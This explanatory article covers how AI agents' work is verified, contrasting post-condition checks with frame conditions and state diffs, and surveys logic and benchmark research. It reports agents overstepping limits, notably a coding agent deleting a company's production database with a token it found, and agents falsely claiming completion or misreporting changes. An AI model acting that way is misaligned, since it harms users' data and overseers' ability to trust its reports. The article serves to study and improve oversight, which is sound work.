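# Frame conditions and unchecked side effects when an AI agent's work is verified by its result

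## What does a passed post-condition check leave unsaid?

An AI agent here means an AI system that acts on software through tool calls, which are structured commands that edit a file, update a database record or send a message. When the agent stops, it usually reports that it has finished the task. Language models sometimes report success for work they have not done, so many developers use a verifier, a separate program or model that inspects the result and accepts or rejects the agent's claim.

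The verifier inspects the state, meaning everything stored at one moment in the systems the agent can act on, such as files, calendar entries, database rows and access rights. It usually tests a post-condition, a statement that must be true of the state after the task, such as "The file has its new name." A passed test shows that the requested effect is present, but it shows nothing about the rest of the state.

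Suppose a workspace has 1,070 items: 1,000 files, 50 calendar events and 20 sharing permissions. One file is a draft report, and one permission is Dana's entry for that file, currently "no access". A user tells an agent to "rename the draft report and give Dana read access". The obvious post-condition is that the file has its new name and Dana's entry is "read". This covers two items and leaves the other 1,068 free, meaning that the post-condition is true whatever happens to them. An agent that makes both changes would pass even if it also deleted last year's budget or cleared the calendar. Even if deletion were the only thing that could happen to a free item, 2^1,068 different end states would satisfy the post-condition, and the user wanted only one of them. The check is also incomplete for the two covered items. It tests the report's name but not its text, so an agent that renamed the report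 and emptied it would pass.

### A three-valued verifier

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a verifier for tools with unreliable replies. For example, if an agent asks a server to record an invoice and the connection times out, the server may or may not have recorded it, and an agent that simply tries again can create a second invoice. The paper describes a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response, S is the state before the action and S′ is the state after it. The post-condition C(S′) is a yes-or-no function of the later state that equals 1 if and only if all the expected effects of the action are fully and correctly in place.

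The verifier evaluates the post-condition C by reading the state and never writes to it, so running it several times does no harm. It returns "true" if C holds, "false" if it does not, and "unknown" if the state is inconclusive, for instance because one copy of a database has not yet received an update. A wrapper around the agent's tools calls the verifier only after an ambiguous response, so the verifier does not check plain success responses. On "true" the wrapper reports success, on "unknown" it waits and checks again, and on "false" it repeats the action with a key that lets the server recognise a duplicate.

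For the task of activating a customer, the post-condition C tests that the customer's status is active and that the activation date is not empty. For the invoice task, it tests that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues insist that a verifier must be complete, meaning that it checks every expected effect, since one that checked only whether a row exists would accept a half-written invoice. Neither formula refers to any other customer or invoice, or to a second copy of the same row. C also does not refer to S, the state before the action. "Unchanged" is a relation between two states, so a formula over only S′, the state after the action, cannot express it unless somebody has first copied the old values into the formula.

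The researchers therefore had to count duplicates separately. In their simulated environment, with faults at the highest setting, an agent that retried blindly reached the right final state in 24 of 25 invoice runs (96%) and left duplicate effects in 19 (76%), so at least 18 runs did both. The wrapper cut the duplicate rate to 20%. It reduces only the unwanted changes that come from repeating a requested action and offers no protection against an unrelated deletion.

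### Stricter evidence, same scope

Other verifiers require better evidence for the requested effect but check little beyond it. *StateAct* (2026) describes a "finish gate" for agents that operate a computer. When the main agent says it is done, a separate checker receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but cannot edit anything. It never sees the main agent's account of its work. It has to find the requested result in the stored artefact, such as the formulas in a saved spreadsheet, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent made. A rejection sends the main agent back to fix the gap, up to three times. These are sensible defences against a false claim of completion, but none of them gives the gate a copy of the machine as it was before the task.

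*ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a contract, with one condition that must hold before the call and another that must hold after it. For a tool that lists files, the post-condition is that the returned list matches the contents of the current directory. Once that holds, the system adds the latest listing to its symbolic record of the state. The rest of the record stays the same by construction, whether or not the real file system did, so the system assumes that nothing else changed.

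In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of agent on three business platforms. They acknowledge that their validators check that the requested state exists, "not that nothing else changed". In one run, an agent that had to create a single problem record (an entry for a fault under investigation) created two, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004. The validator found a matching record and scored the run a success.

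The verdict can depend entirely on whether the damage falls in a field the checks cover. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran agents on simulated customer-service and IT-service systems and compared the built-in checks with a full record of what had changed in the database. In one task, a change request needed a board's approval, and the agent should have stopped and waited for it. The built-in checks covered only whether a certain incident had been reopened and whether the change request was still at its "implement" stage. Of the 58 damaging runs recorded on this task, the checks failed all 37 in which the agent changed the request's status and passed all 21 in which it left the status alone but altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan.

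### Goal reached and frame kept

The user with the draft report wants two things, and only one of them is in the post-condition.

- **Goal reached:** C(S′) is true. The report has its new name and Dana can read it.
- **Frame kept:** everything the request does not cover is the same in S′ as it was in S, and S′ contains no extra items.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to agents that work through graphical interfaces. It defines a task as valid if and only if the observed state satisfies both the desired state and a "preservation scope", a set of facts that must stay undisturbed. For example, moving a meeting must not alter the room reservation or the attendees' notes, and a run that moves the meeting but changes either of these fails. A verifier separate from the agent checks both conditions on fresh screenshots. It also looks for evidence that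 the agent made the requested change, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing when the post-condition was already true.

This improves on testing the goal alone, but the preservation scope contains only facts that somebody has listed and that a screen can show. A user who protects ten of the 1,068 free items in the workspace leaves the other 1,058 unprotected. Logicians have long studied the difficulty of fully stating "and nothing else changed", which they call the frame problem.

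Neither half of the requirement implies the other, as four possible runs in the workspace show.

| What the agent does | Goal reached | Frame kept | Post-condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the report, gives Dana access, stops | yes | yes | pass |
| Does the same and deletes another file | yes | no | pass |
| Does nothing | no | yes | fail |
| Renames the wrong file and stops | no | no | fail |

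The verdict depends only on the goal column. Checking only the frame would be no better, because an agent that does nothing would pass. For this reason, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, scores the goal and the agent's unauthorised changes separately. Its runs include all four combinations of the two results.

### Frame conditions and side effects

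A frame condition states what must be the same after the task as before it. The term comes from program specification. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses it for the part of a specification that fixes which memory locations a function may modify. In the paper's example, a small C function reads two numbers from a buffer and stores their sum at a location called `eaten`. The clause `assigns *eaten` means that the function may change only that location. This protects all the rest of memory, which no list of protected facts could do.

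The example also shows how little a passed check can mean when the specification is weak. A proof tool fully verified a contract for this function whose only post-condition was that it returns 0 or −1, which doesn't cover the sum. Even with the `assigns` clause added, the sum can be wrong. If the caller chooses a location for the result inside the buffer, the function overwrites the second number before reading it, and 3 plus 5 comes out as 6. The contract was still fully proved, because the function changed only what the clause allowed and the contract didn't require the result's location to be separate from the input.

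Here, a side effect is any effect of the agent's actions that the request neither asked for nor permitted. Programmers use the term more broadly, for any observable effect of a function beyond returning a value, so renaming the report would itself be a side effect in their sense. A side effect in the narrower sense also differs from a violation of a frame condition. Renaming a file may update a "last changed" date, which nobody asked for and hardly anybody would mind. A strict frame condition forbids that update, but it is not a side effect if the request tacitly allows it. Conversely, an email to an outside address can be a side effect even if every item in the workspace is the same afterwards.

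Side effects are different from failure at the task. Khurdi draws the line by authorisation: a wrong outcome within the agent's remit is a failed task, while damage requires an irreversible change outside it. If the agent misspells the report's new name, the task has failed and there is no side effect. If it gets the name right and deletes the budget, there is a side effect and the task has succeeded. (The definition used here is broader than Khurdi's damage, since it includes changes that someone could easily undo.)

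A side effect can also occur when the request is not malicious. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses the term "collateral damage" for changes made during ordinary work that fall outside what the user authorised, and distinguishes it from misuse because the request is benign. In one of its tasks, the user wants a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the trap is a linked internal ticket on which an agent trying to be helpful may also comment. The comment may be harmless, but it counts as collateral damage because nobody authorised it, and the benchmark does not try to measure severity. Misuse can occur without a side effect in the sense used here. If a user tells an agent to delete a colleague's files and the agent deletes exactly those files, the post-condition is true and the frame is intact, so a frame condition will not catch whatever is wrong.

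### The PocketOS deletion

Side effects can be much larger than a stray comment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. It did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, while working on a routine task in the staging environment, which is meant for testing. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds. Some rental companies could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect their cars.

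Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine, the token was valid for the whole account, and the interface it called made deletions immediately and irreversibly. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The published accounts describe no verifier or check of the staging task, so the incident is an example of a side effect, not of a check that missed one.

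Crane announced the recovery of the data that weekend, and both he and Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Techzine reported that data from the previous few months could not be fully recovered, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, which fits Crane's announcement better. Railway has since changed the interface so that deletions can be reversed for 48 hours.

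## Why is it hard to state that nothing else may change?

The user with the draft report wants a new file name, read access for Dana and no change to the other 1,068 items. The last requirement takes four words in English, "and nothing else changed", but far more in formal logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to prove in advance what its own actions would achieve, not to check finished work, and they found that what an action leaves unchanged can't be deduced from a description of what it changes.

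### A telephone that might vanish

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, recounts the example that exposed the problem. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that a person can start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. They wrote axioms, the statements that a proof takes as given, for the conditions and effects of both actions. Even when the caller had a telephone and a phone book and the other person was at home, the proof failed because the axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. They repaired it by adding statements, called frame axioms, that the caller's possessions and the other person's location stay the same during the search.

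*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler example. One effect axiom states that an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour, and another states that an object is in a given place after someone moves it there. Someone paints a red object blue in the house, then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every possible world that fits the axioms, and these axioms fit a world in which moving an object changes its colour. The missing information can be supplied by two frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

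Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. If the agent has 30 tools, the workspace's 1,070 items require 30 × 1,070 = 32,100 statements, such as "sending an email does not change last year's budget" or "renaming changes the budget only if the budget is the file being renamed". A 31st tool would add another 1,070. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, double the estimate to 2 × M × N, because what is false must also stay false. For example, if Dana has no access to the budget, sending an email must not give her access. The workspace then requires 64,200 statements, even with each item counted as a single property, although a file has at least a name, a text and an owner.

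Variables shorten the list because a single axiom, "renaming a file changes no calendar event", covers all 50 events. The number of axioms then depends on how many kinds of property there are and no longer on the number of items. With 12 kinds of property, 30 tools would need at most 360 such axioms. Schubert notes that Robert Kowalski had gone further in 1979 and reduced all the frame axioms for an action to one by letting a variable range over the properties themselves.

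Shorter axioms can still be false. Schubert points out that, in real life, a person looking at the phone book can't be sure that other people, or even their own possessions, will stay put. "Sending an email does not change the budget" is false whenever a colleague edits the budget while the email is being sent.

### Persistence as a default

People manage without frame axioms because they assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. The law has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless the object lands in paint. Classical logic cannot express such a law, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion.

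Raymond Reiter proposed a logic with defaults in 1980. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* explains it with an example in which Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. Reiter's frame default is a rule of inference. If a person was in the room before, and assuming they are still there contradicts nothing else, we conclude that they are. A matching rule covers people outside. From these two rules, we can conclude that Alice is still in the room and Carol is still outside. The rule for people outside does not apply to Bob, because "Bob is still outside" contradicts the known effect of entering.

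McCarthy proposed treating every change as an abnormality and accepting only those histories whose abnormalities cannot be reduced. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed a flaw in this proposal with the Yale shooting scenario. Fred is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits a while and shoots at him. In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. In another, the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Each history has an abnormal change that the other lacks, so McCarthy's method rules out neither, and Fred's death does not follow.

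Lifschitz argues that Hanks and McDermott's scenario never refuted Reiter's own default, which they had not used. By 2001, a program was using that default to check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

"Solved" here means that a program can draw the conclusions a sensible person would draw. Those are the wrong kind of conclusions for checking an agent, because under the default assumption the program concludes that "the budget is unchanged" exactly when it has no information about the budget. *ToolGate* depends on the same assumption, since its symbolic record keeps every entry that a tool call does not update.

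### Listing what can cause each change

Andrew Haas suggested a different approach in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name explanation closure. For each property, it lists every action that could change that property. In Schubert's example, if a robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action was putting the object down or dropping it. Ordinary deduction, without defaults, then shows that the robot is still holding the object after any other action, such as walking.

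Explanation closure needs fewer axioms because few actions change any given property, while each action leaves many properties unchanged. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) counts one axiom per property, or two in Reiter's version, instead of one for every pair of action and property.

Explanation closure also works when a relevant fact is unknown. Suppose a fragile object breaks when dropped, and nobody knows whether a certain cup is fragile. Schubert's axiom is that an object breaks only if the robot drops it. If the robot drops the cup, the axiom correctly implies neither that the cup broke nor that it did not break. A method that minimises change would conclude that the cup survived and therefore was not fragile. It would likewise conclude that the server recorded nothing from the invoice call that timed out.

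Reiter combined the effects of actions and their non-effects in a single formula per property, the successor-state axiom. Brachman and Levesque derive it step by step. For a property F, gather every way in which an action can make F true into one condition, P, and every way in which an action can make F false into another, N. Assume that both lists are complete, that no action satisfies P and N at once, and that tools with different names are different actions. Then everything about how F changes or persists is equivalent to

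`F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))`

where s is a situation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in s, and ≡ means "if and only if". In words, F is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action did not make it false.

For read access in the workspace, with p for a person and f for a file, the axiom might be:

`CanRead(p, f, do(a, s)) ≡ a = grant(p, f) ∨ (CanRead(p, f, s) ∧ a ≠ revoke(p, f) ∧ a ≠ deleteFile(f))`

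Suppose the agent grants Dana access to the report and then renames the report. Dana could read it before the renaming, and renaming neither revokes her access nor deletes the report, so she can still read it. The same reasoning covers all 27 tools that the axiom does not mention. It also shows that Dana has not gained access to the budget, because she had none before and neither action granted it. The workspace needs 1,070 of these axioms when they are written item by item, plus 30 that state when each tool can run. The total is 1,100 instead of 32,100, not counting the axioms that keep the tools' names distinct.

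Methods for stating that nothing else changes rely on strong assumptions. Brachman and Levesque list several: the effects are complete and deterministic, every change results from a known action, and actions happen one at a time. Schubert restricts his method to insulated, predictable worlds without booby-trapped boxes or meteor strikes. He also admits there is no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which properties.

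A workspace shared with other users routinely breaks these assumptions. Many agents also have a tool that runs any command the agent types. Such a tool can rename, empty or delete any file, so it belongs in the list of possible causes for every file property. The method saves work only when few actions affect each property. With this tool, we can use the axiom for the budget to conclude that the budget is unchanged only if the agent ran no commands or somebody has worked out what each command does.

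### The deleted folder and its sharing links

Even in a closed world with simple tools, a list of direct effects goes wrong. Suppose a folder has three sharing links, web addresses that let anyone who holds them open the folder. An obvious successor-state axiom for links is:

`LinkWorks(l, do(a, s)) ≡ a = createLink(l) ∨ (LinkWorks(l, s) ∧ a ≠ revokeLink(l))`

The agent deletes the folder. Deleting a folder is not revoking a link, so the axiom implies that all three links still work, but none of them do. The axiom for read access has the same fault, because it accounts for deleting the file but not for deleting the folder that contains it.

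One difficulty is the ramification problem, which *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* defines as the frame problem for actions with indirect effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must also update its record of the location of the spoon resting in the cup.

If the link axiom had an exception for deleted folders, it would need another for folders inside a deleted folder, and another for the closing of the owner's account. Schubert avoids such a list by defining a general relation, "carries". In his robot's world, an object carries its own parts, whatever is in it, on it or held by it, and whatever those things carry in turn. An object leaves its place only if the robot walks away and either is that object or is carrying it. From these axioms he proves that when the robot picks up a blue box with a cup inside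 and walks off, the cup's location changes, the box stays blue and a doormat elsewhere stays where it was. The axioms don't determine where a video camera at the robot's starting point ends up, since it might be attached to the robot. In the workspace, "inside" could replace "carries".

This works if somebody knows how one change causes others. In the Space Shuttle program, flipping a switch directly changed only the switch, and the other changes followed from rules about the device. According to Lifschitz, the program's developers chose Reiter's default because explanation closure is not straightforward to extend to such indirect effects.

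A constraint such as "a working link points to an existing folder" is a natural shortcut for deriving an action's side effects, but it doesn't determine which fact must change to satisfy it. If the agent deletes the folder, the constraint correctly implies that the link stops working. But suppose the agent creates a link to a folder that somebody deleted yesterday, and the effect axiom for creating a link is simply that the link works afterwards. The constraint then implies that the folder exists again. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* argues that constraints on truth values are therefore too weak and that causation has to be stated explicitly. The paper adds a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something caused the proposition p to have the truth value v in situation s.

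A frame condition that ignores indirect effects makes a false prediction, and a verifier that enforces it sets a requirement no agent can meet. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete a folder, and the service automatically removes the links to it. If the frame condition requires everything else to stay the same, any agent that deletes the folder will fail. But exempting every consequence of the requested action would be too lenient, because the user may not have known that customers were still using those links.

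### "And nothing else" in program specifications

Programmers met the same problem when they specified a procedure by its post-condition and a pre-condition, which must be true before it runs. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"And nothing else"*, gave examples in which such specifications become long, cumbersome and hard to change. The problem was especially serious in object-oriented programs, where one class inherits the specifications of another. They attributed it to the lack of a way to state that a procedure changes nothing except what its specification explicitly provides for, and they connected this with the frame problem in artificial intelligence, then over twenty years old.

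Borgida and colleagues' remedy was explanation closure, applied to procedures instead of the robot's actions. It needs only standard predicate logic, so existing theorem provers can handle it. They outlined an algorithm that generates the closure axioms from the pre- and post-conditions, if these are written in a restricted language. They thought closure would also remind the person writing the specification of things she may have left out. Anyone who tries to complete the sentence "a sharing permission changes only if ..." has to go through the agent's tools one by one, and may notice that closing a user's account can change a permission too.

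Today the more common solution is to attach the list to the procedure. OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against their specifications, has a tutorial with two counters and a method that adds 1 to the first. The method's post-condition is that the first counter is 1 higher than before. A test sets both counters to 0, calls the method and asserts that the first counter is now 1 and the second is still 0. OpenJML proves the assertion about the first counter but cannot prove the one about the second, although the method's code never touches the second counter. It checks the call using only the method's specification, which does not rule out a change to the second counter.

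A programmer could add the post-condition "the second counter is unchanged", and the proof would succeed. In a larger program this becomes impractical, partly because the caller may have variables that the method cannot refer to. The tutorial instead adds the clause `assignable counter1`, the Java counterpart of the `assigns` clause in *AutoFraming*, and both claims can then be proved. Without such a clause, OpenJML uses the default `assignable \everything`, which allows any location to change, so hardly anything about the caller can be proved. Reiter's default is the opposite, since it assumes that anything not stated to change stays the same.

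Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the keyword `modifies`. A renaming method could have this specification, where a `File` object has a name and a text:

```
method Rename(f: File, newName: string)
  modifies f
  ensures f.name == newName
  ensures f.text == old(f.text)
```

The `modifies` line protects every other existing file. It permits changes to any field of `f`, so the second `ensures` line is needed to protect the text. An implementation that renamed the report and emptied it would satisfy the first `ensures` line but violate the second.

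Several details of these clauses matter for anyone who wants to borrow the idea for agents.

- In OpenJML, assigning a location its existing value is a violation if the location is not listed. The rule concerns the act of writing, so it is stricter than a comparison of values before and after.
- OpenJML interprets the listed expressions in the state before the call. For a renaming task, "the file called draft report" has to mean the file that had that name at the start. Otherwise an agent could give the name to another file and then edit it freely.
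- A method in Dafny may always create new objects and modify those, whatever its `modifies` clause contains. The agent that created two problem records instead of one would not have violated such a clause. Forbidding the duplicate takes a further condition, for example that the table of records gains exactly one row.

Stating that nothing else may change is also hard because two names might refer to the same thing. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* gives an example with two cells, c1 and c2. c1 holds 5, and the program sets c2 to 10. A contract that guarantees only the new value of c2 does not guarantee that c1 still holds 5, so the contract must also limit the memory that the method may modify. Even "this method modifies only c2" is not enough if c1 and c2 might be two names for one cell. Dafny programmers can handle this with dynamic frames, in which each object keeps a record,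 used only in proofs, of the memory that represents it. The specifications require that the records of different objects do not overlap.

### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the requirement of non-overlap into the logic itself. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when the program C starts, C runs without a memory error and Q is true if it finishes. The formula P * R means that memory divides into two separate parts, one of which satisfies P and the other R. The frame rule is then:

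from `{P} C {Q}`, infer `{P * R} C {Q * R}`

provided that C does not assign to any variable that appears in R.

Suppose C is a program that writes 4 at the address x, and "x ↦ 3" means that the address x holds 3. A proof about that one cell establishes {x ↦ 3} C {x ↦ 4}. The frame rule then gives {x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} C {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}. Here R is y ↦ 3, but it could also describe a million other cells. The star means that x and y are different addresses. With an ordinary "and" in its place, the inference would be unsafe, because x and y could be the same address, and y would then hold 4 at the end.

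The condition on variables is needed for a different reason. Suppose C adds 1 to the variable y and touches no memory cell. The cell that held 3 still holds 3, but "the address y holds 3" now refers to the next cell and may be false. Similarly, an agent that changes its current folder has edited no file, but "the current folder contains the budget" may no longer be true.

The rule depends on reading {P} C {Q} strictly. If C accesses memory outside the part that P describes, that counts as a memory error. A proof of {P} C {Q} therefore also proves that C stays inside that part, apart from any new memory it allocates. So the proof about the cell that changed also shows that nothing else changed, but such a proof is possible only because someone could examine every instruction in C.

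### Predicting and looking

An agent's verifier rarely has such a program to examine. A language model chooses each tool call during the run, so there is no fixed text to verify beforehand. The tool is often a service on someone else's server, with a description of its effects but no code to inspect. A `modifies` clause for such a tool would be a promise by the supplier, whereas in Dafny the verifier enforces it.

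*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies contracts to an agent's individual tool calls. As in *ToolGate*, each tool has a pre-condition and a post-condition, but the proof checker Lean verifies both. The post-condition is a formula over the states before and after the call, so unlike C(S′) it can express that something is unchanged. The certificate also requires a proof that running the action on the earlier state produces the later one, which depends on an accurate model of what the tool does. Koomullil only sketches frame rules from separation logic, as a future extension.

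In the paper's test of the conditions that apply before a call, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into agents' runs on a small file system. The contracts blocked 12, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5. Of the 6 that got past the contracts, 5 were deletions within a limit that the contract allowed, and 1 moved a recently changed file with a tool whose contract had no condition on the file's age. No action that violated a stated condition got through. These 6 did because people had not thought to write conditions that ruled them out.

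McCarthy and Hayes's planner had to infer that the telephone would still be there, but a verifier that runs after the agent has stopped can check. If someone saved a copy of the earlier state, the verifier can compare it with the later one, item by item. In the workspace, this takes 1,070 comparisons, regardless of which of the 30 tools the agent used or in what order. The comparison also reveals the dead links, without any axiom about folders.

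A verifier can look for side effects by comparing copies of the system from before and after the agent's work. However, it has to see every change, and the comparison covers only what both copies capture, so it can miss an email the agent sent.

The other difficulty is to specify which changes were allowed, for instance in a list, and this starts with choosing what to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who invented a property to show why the choice matters. A particle is a "fridgeon" if Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe, so "most things stay the same" is true only for a sensible choice of properties. The same problem arises in software. If a service stores each file's position in alphabetical order, renaming the draft report can change the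 stored position of up to 999 other files, even though the user would say that the agent had changed nothing else.

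## How does comparing the whole state before and after work?

Comparing the state before and after a run does not require knowing what the agent's tools do, but it does require control over the system the agent works in, because every difference counts as the agent's doing. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the start state: load a known set of records and keep everyone else from writing to them.
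2. Take a snapshot, S, which is a stored copy of that state.
3. Run the agent until it stops.
4. Take another snapshot, S′, before anything else can change.
5. Match the items in S and S′ by key, an identifier that an item keeps for as long as it exists, such as a file's internal number.
6. List the state diff. A key that occurs only in S′ is an addition, a key that occurs only in S is a deletion, and a key that occurs in both with different contents is an alteration.

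If a colleague edits the budget between the two snapshots, the edit appears in the diff and looks like the agent's work. Test environments avoid this by giving each run a private copy of the system. In a live workspace, somebody has to check the diff against a log of who changed what.

### A five-entry diff

In the workspace example, the agent is asked to rename the draft report and give Dana read access. It does both, but it also deletes a file that looks like a duplicate of last year's budget and turns on public link sharing, perhaps to make sure Dana can open the report. The diff between the workspace before and after has five entries.

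| Item | Field | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 17 | name | Draft report | Annual report | alteration |
| File 17 | last changed | 3 March, 09:12 | 5 March, 14:30 | alteration |
| Permission 4 (Dana, file 17) | level | no access | read | alteration |
| File 212 | whole item | Budget (copy) | none | deletion |
| Permission 21 (anyone with the link, file 17) | whole item | none | read | addition |

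The post-condition covers the report's name and Dana's permission, so this run passes. The diff shows the deletion and the public link, although nobody had thought to protect the copied budget or forbid public sharing. The other 1,067 original items are identical in both snapshots.

Comparing only the total number of items would miss these changes. The workspace has 1,070 items both before and after the run, because the deleted file and the added permission cancel out.

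The result also depends on which key the program uses to match files. If it matched them by name, it would report the renaming as one file deleted and another added. If it matched them by their position in a list, deleting file 212 would move every later file up one place, and the program would report 788 altered files and one missing from the end.

The diff does not show which of its entries are acceptable. A person can see that two are the requested changes, that the new date follows from the renaming, and that the other two are side effects. A program needs a standard to judge them by, such as a list of permitted changes or, more strictly, a complete example of the right result.

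### Equality with a target state

To create such an example, someone writes a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that performs the task correctly. A program replays it on a fresh copy of the start state S to produce the target state G. The agent passes if and only if S′ = G.

The reference solution for the renaming task has two calls, one to rename the file and one to change Dana's permission. G contains all 1,070 original items, two of them altered. Compared with G, the agent's end state lacks file 212, has an extra permission and has a different "last changed" time on the report. The requested changes don't appear as differences because both states contain them.

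This tests the goal and the frame together without anyone having to write a frame condition, since everything the reference solution doesn't change is the same in G as in S. The replay also covers indirect effects. When the reference solution deletes the folder with the three sharing links, the links stop working in G as well, so an agent that does the same passes. However, every consequence of the reference solution counts as correct, including unwanted ones.

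Somebody must also have already solved the task to produce the target state. That is feasible for a test that many agents will take, but a user with a new request has no reference solution to compare with.

τ-bench, a benchmark released in 2024, is a well-known example of this method. It gives an agent a simulated customer to talk to, a company policy to follow and tools that change the database of a fictional shop or airline. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls τ-bench's method final-state evaluation and notes that many sequences of tool calls can pass if they lead to the target state.

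*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes how the code does this. The code first computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it. Identical data always give the same hash, and different data almost always give different hashes. The code then resets the database, replays the reference actions, computes a second hash and checks whether the two are equal. It also checks that the agent's replies contain certain required strings, such as a price the customer asked for.

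Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, write that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed unrelated state by accident. Chen's account of the code contradicts this. A hash of the database depends on every record in it, so an agent that made the requested exchange and also cancelled another customer's order would end with the wrong hash and fail. However, the hash doesn't show what went wrong, so a refund of the wrong amount and the deletion of a stranger's order produce the same verdict. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, credit τ-bench with partial or indirect checks for side effects, which seems a fairer description.

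### ThinkingBox

Li and colleagues' own benchmark, ThinkingBox, applies the same method to a wider range of office work and reports where the states differ. Microsoft released it in August 2026 with 507 customer-service and internal-support tasks set in five fictional companies.

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. In the target state, the list contains "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", and the ticket is solved with the resolution "modification-completed". One line of the test compares the hash of the resulting database with the hash of the target. An agent fails if it tells the guest the request has been added but leaves the list empty.

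The agent should also tell the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability. That statement is in the agent's reply, not the database, so a language model checks it separately. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a check. On the other 477, an agent still passes if it makes the right changes and then misreports them to the customer.

Each attempt runs on its own freshly started servers loaded with the same records, so parallel attempts can't affect one another. The system shuts the servers down afterwards, even if the run has failed. Copying the whole state takes few resources because the companies are tiny, with between 72 and 231 database rows each. Their size also means an agent has few unrelated records to damage, so the results may understate how often it would damage some in a real company.

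At release, Microsoft reported results for 12 models with 20 trials per task. GPT-5.4 passed the highest share of its trials (65.36%) and Mistral-Large-3 the lowest (4.66%). Li and colleagues have since added more models, and Claude Opus 5 now leads narrowly with 66.50%. They also analysed what was wrong in the 79,853 trials, out of 121,680, that 12 models failed. A trial can appear in several rows of this table.

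| Difference from the target state | Failed trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in a field | 61,973 | 77.61% |
| Wrong number of items in a collection | 45,510 | 56.99% |
| Extra, unintended state or side effect | 34,575 | 43.30% |
| Missing state or side effect | 20,250 | 25.36% |

Agents therefore left something extra in 28% of all trials. All of these trials failed, because a single extra record in the database fails a trial. The figures don't show how many of the 34,575 trials would have passed without the extra effect, and in many of them the agent may also have got the task wrong. "Extra" here means absent from the target state, which is not quite the same as a side effect. In one published failure, a customer asked for more time to pay an insurance bill and the agent granted it, although she had already used the two extensions company policy allowed. The third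 extension counted as extra because it wasn't in the target state, but the customer had asked for it.

Most of the failures would have been hard to spot without the comparison. In 67.24% of them, the agent called at least one tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally.

Li and colleagues also used the pass-or-fail verdict as the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B on tasks separate from the benchmark, which raised its benchmark score from 51.70% to 60.78%. Because a run that leaves an extra record earns no reward, this kind of training penalises side effects that nobody has listed.

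### Differences that mean nothing

Two runs that do the same work can leave different data behind. In the workspace, the "last changed" time on the report depends on when the agent renamed it, so the check S′ = G would fail even for a perfect run. The program has to normalise both states, removing differences of this kind, before it compares them.

Timestamps are the simplest case. The program can delete the timestamp field from both states, or the designers can control the clock. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, fixes all data, dates and time zones in its copies of 11 popular websites. ThinkingBox also sets a fixed time for each task. In one task, the target state includes a ticket last updated at 13:00:10 on 1 October 2025, which no agent tested in 2026 could have matched with a real clock.

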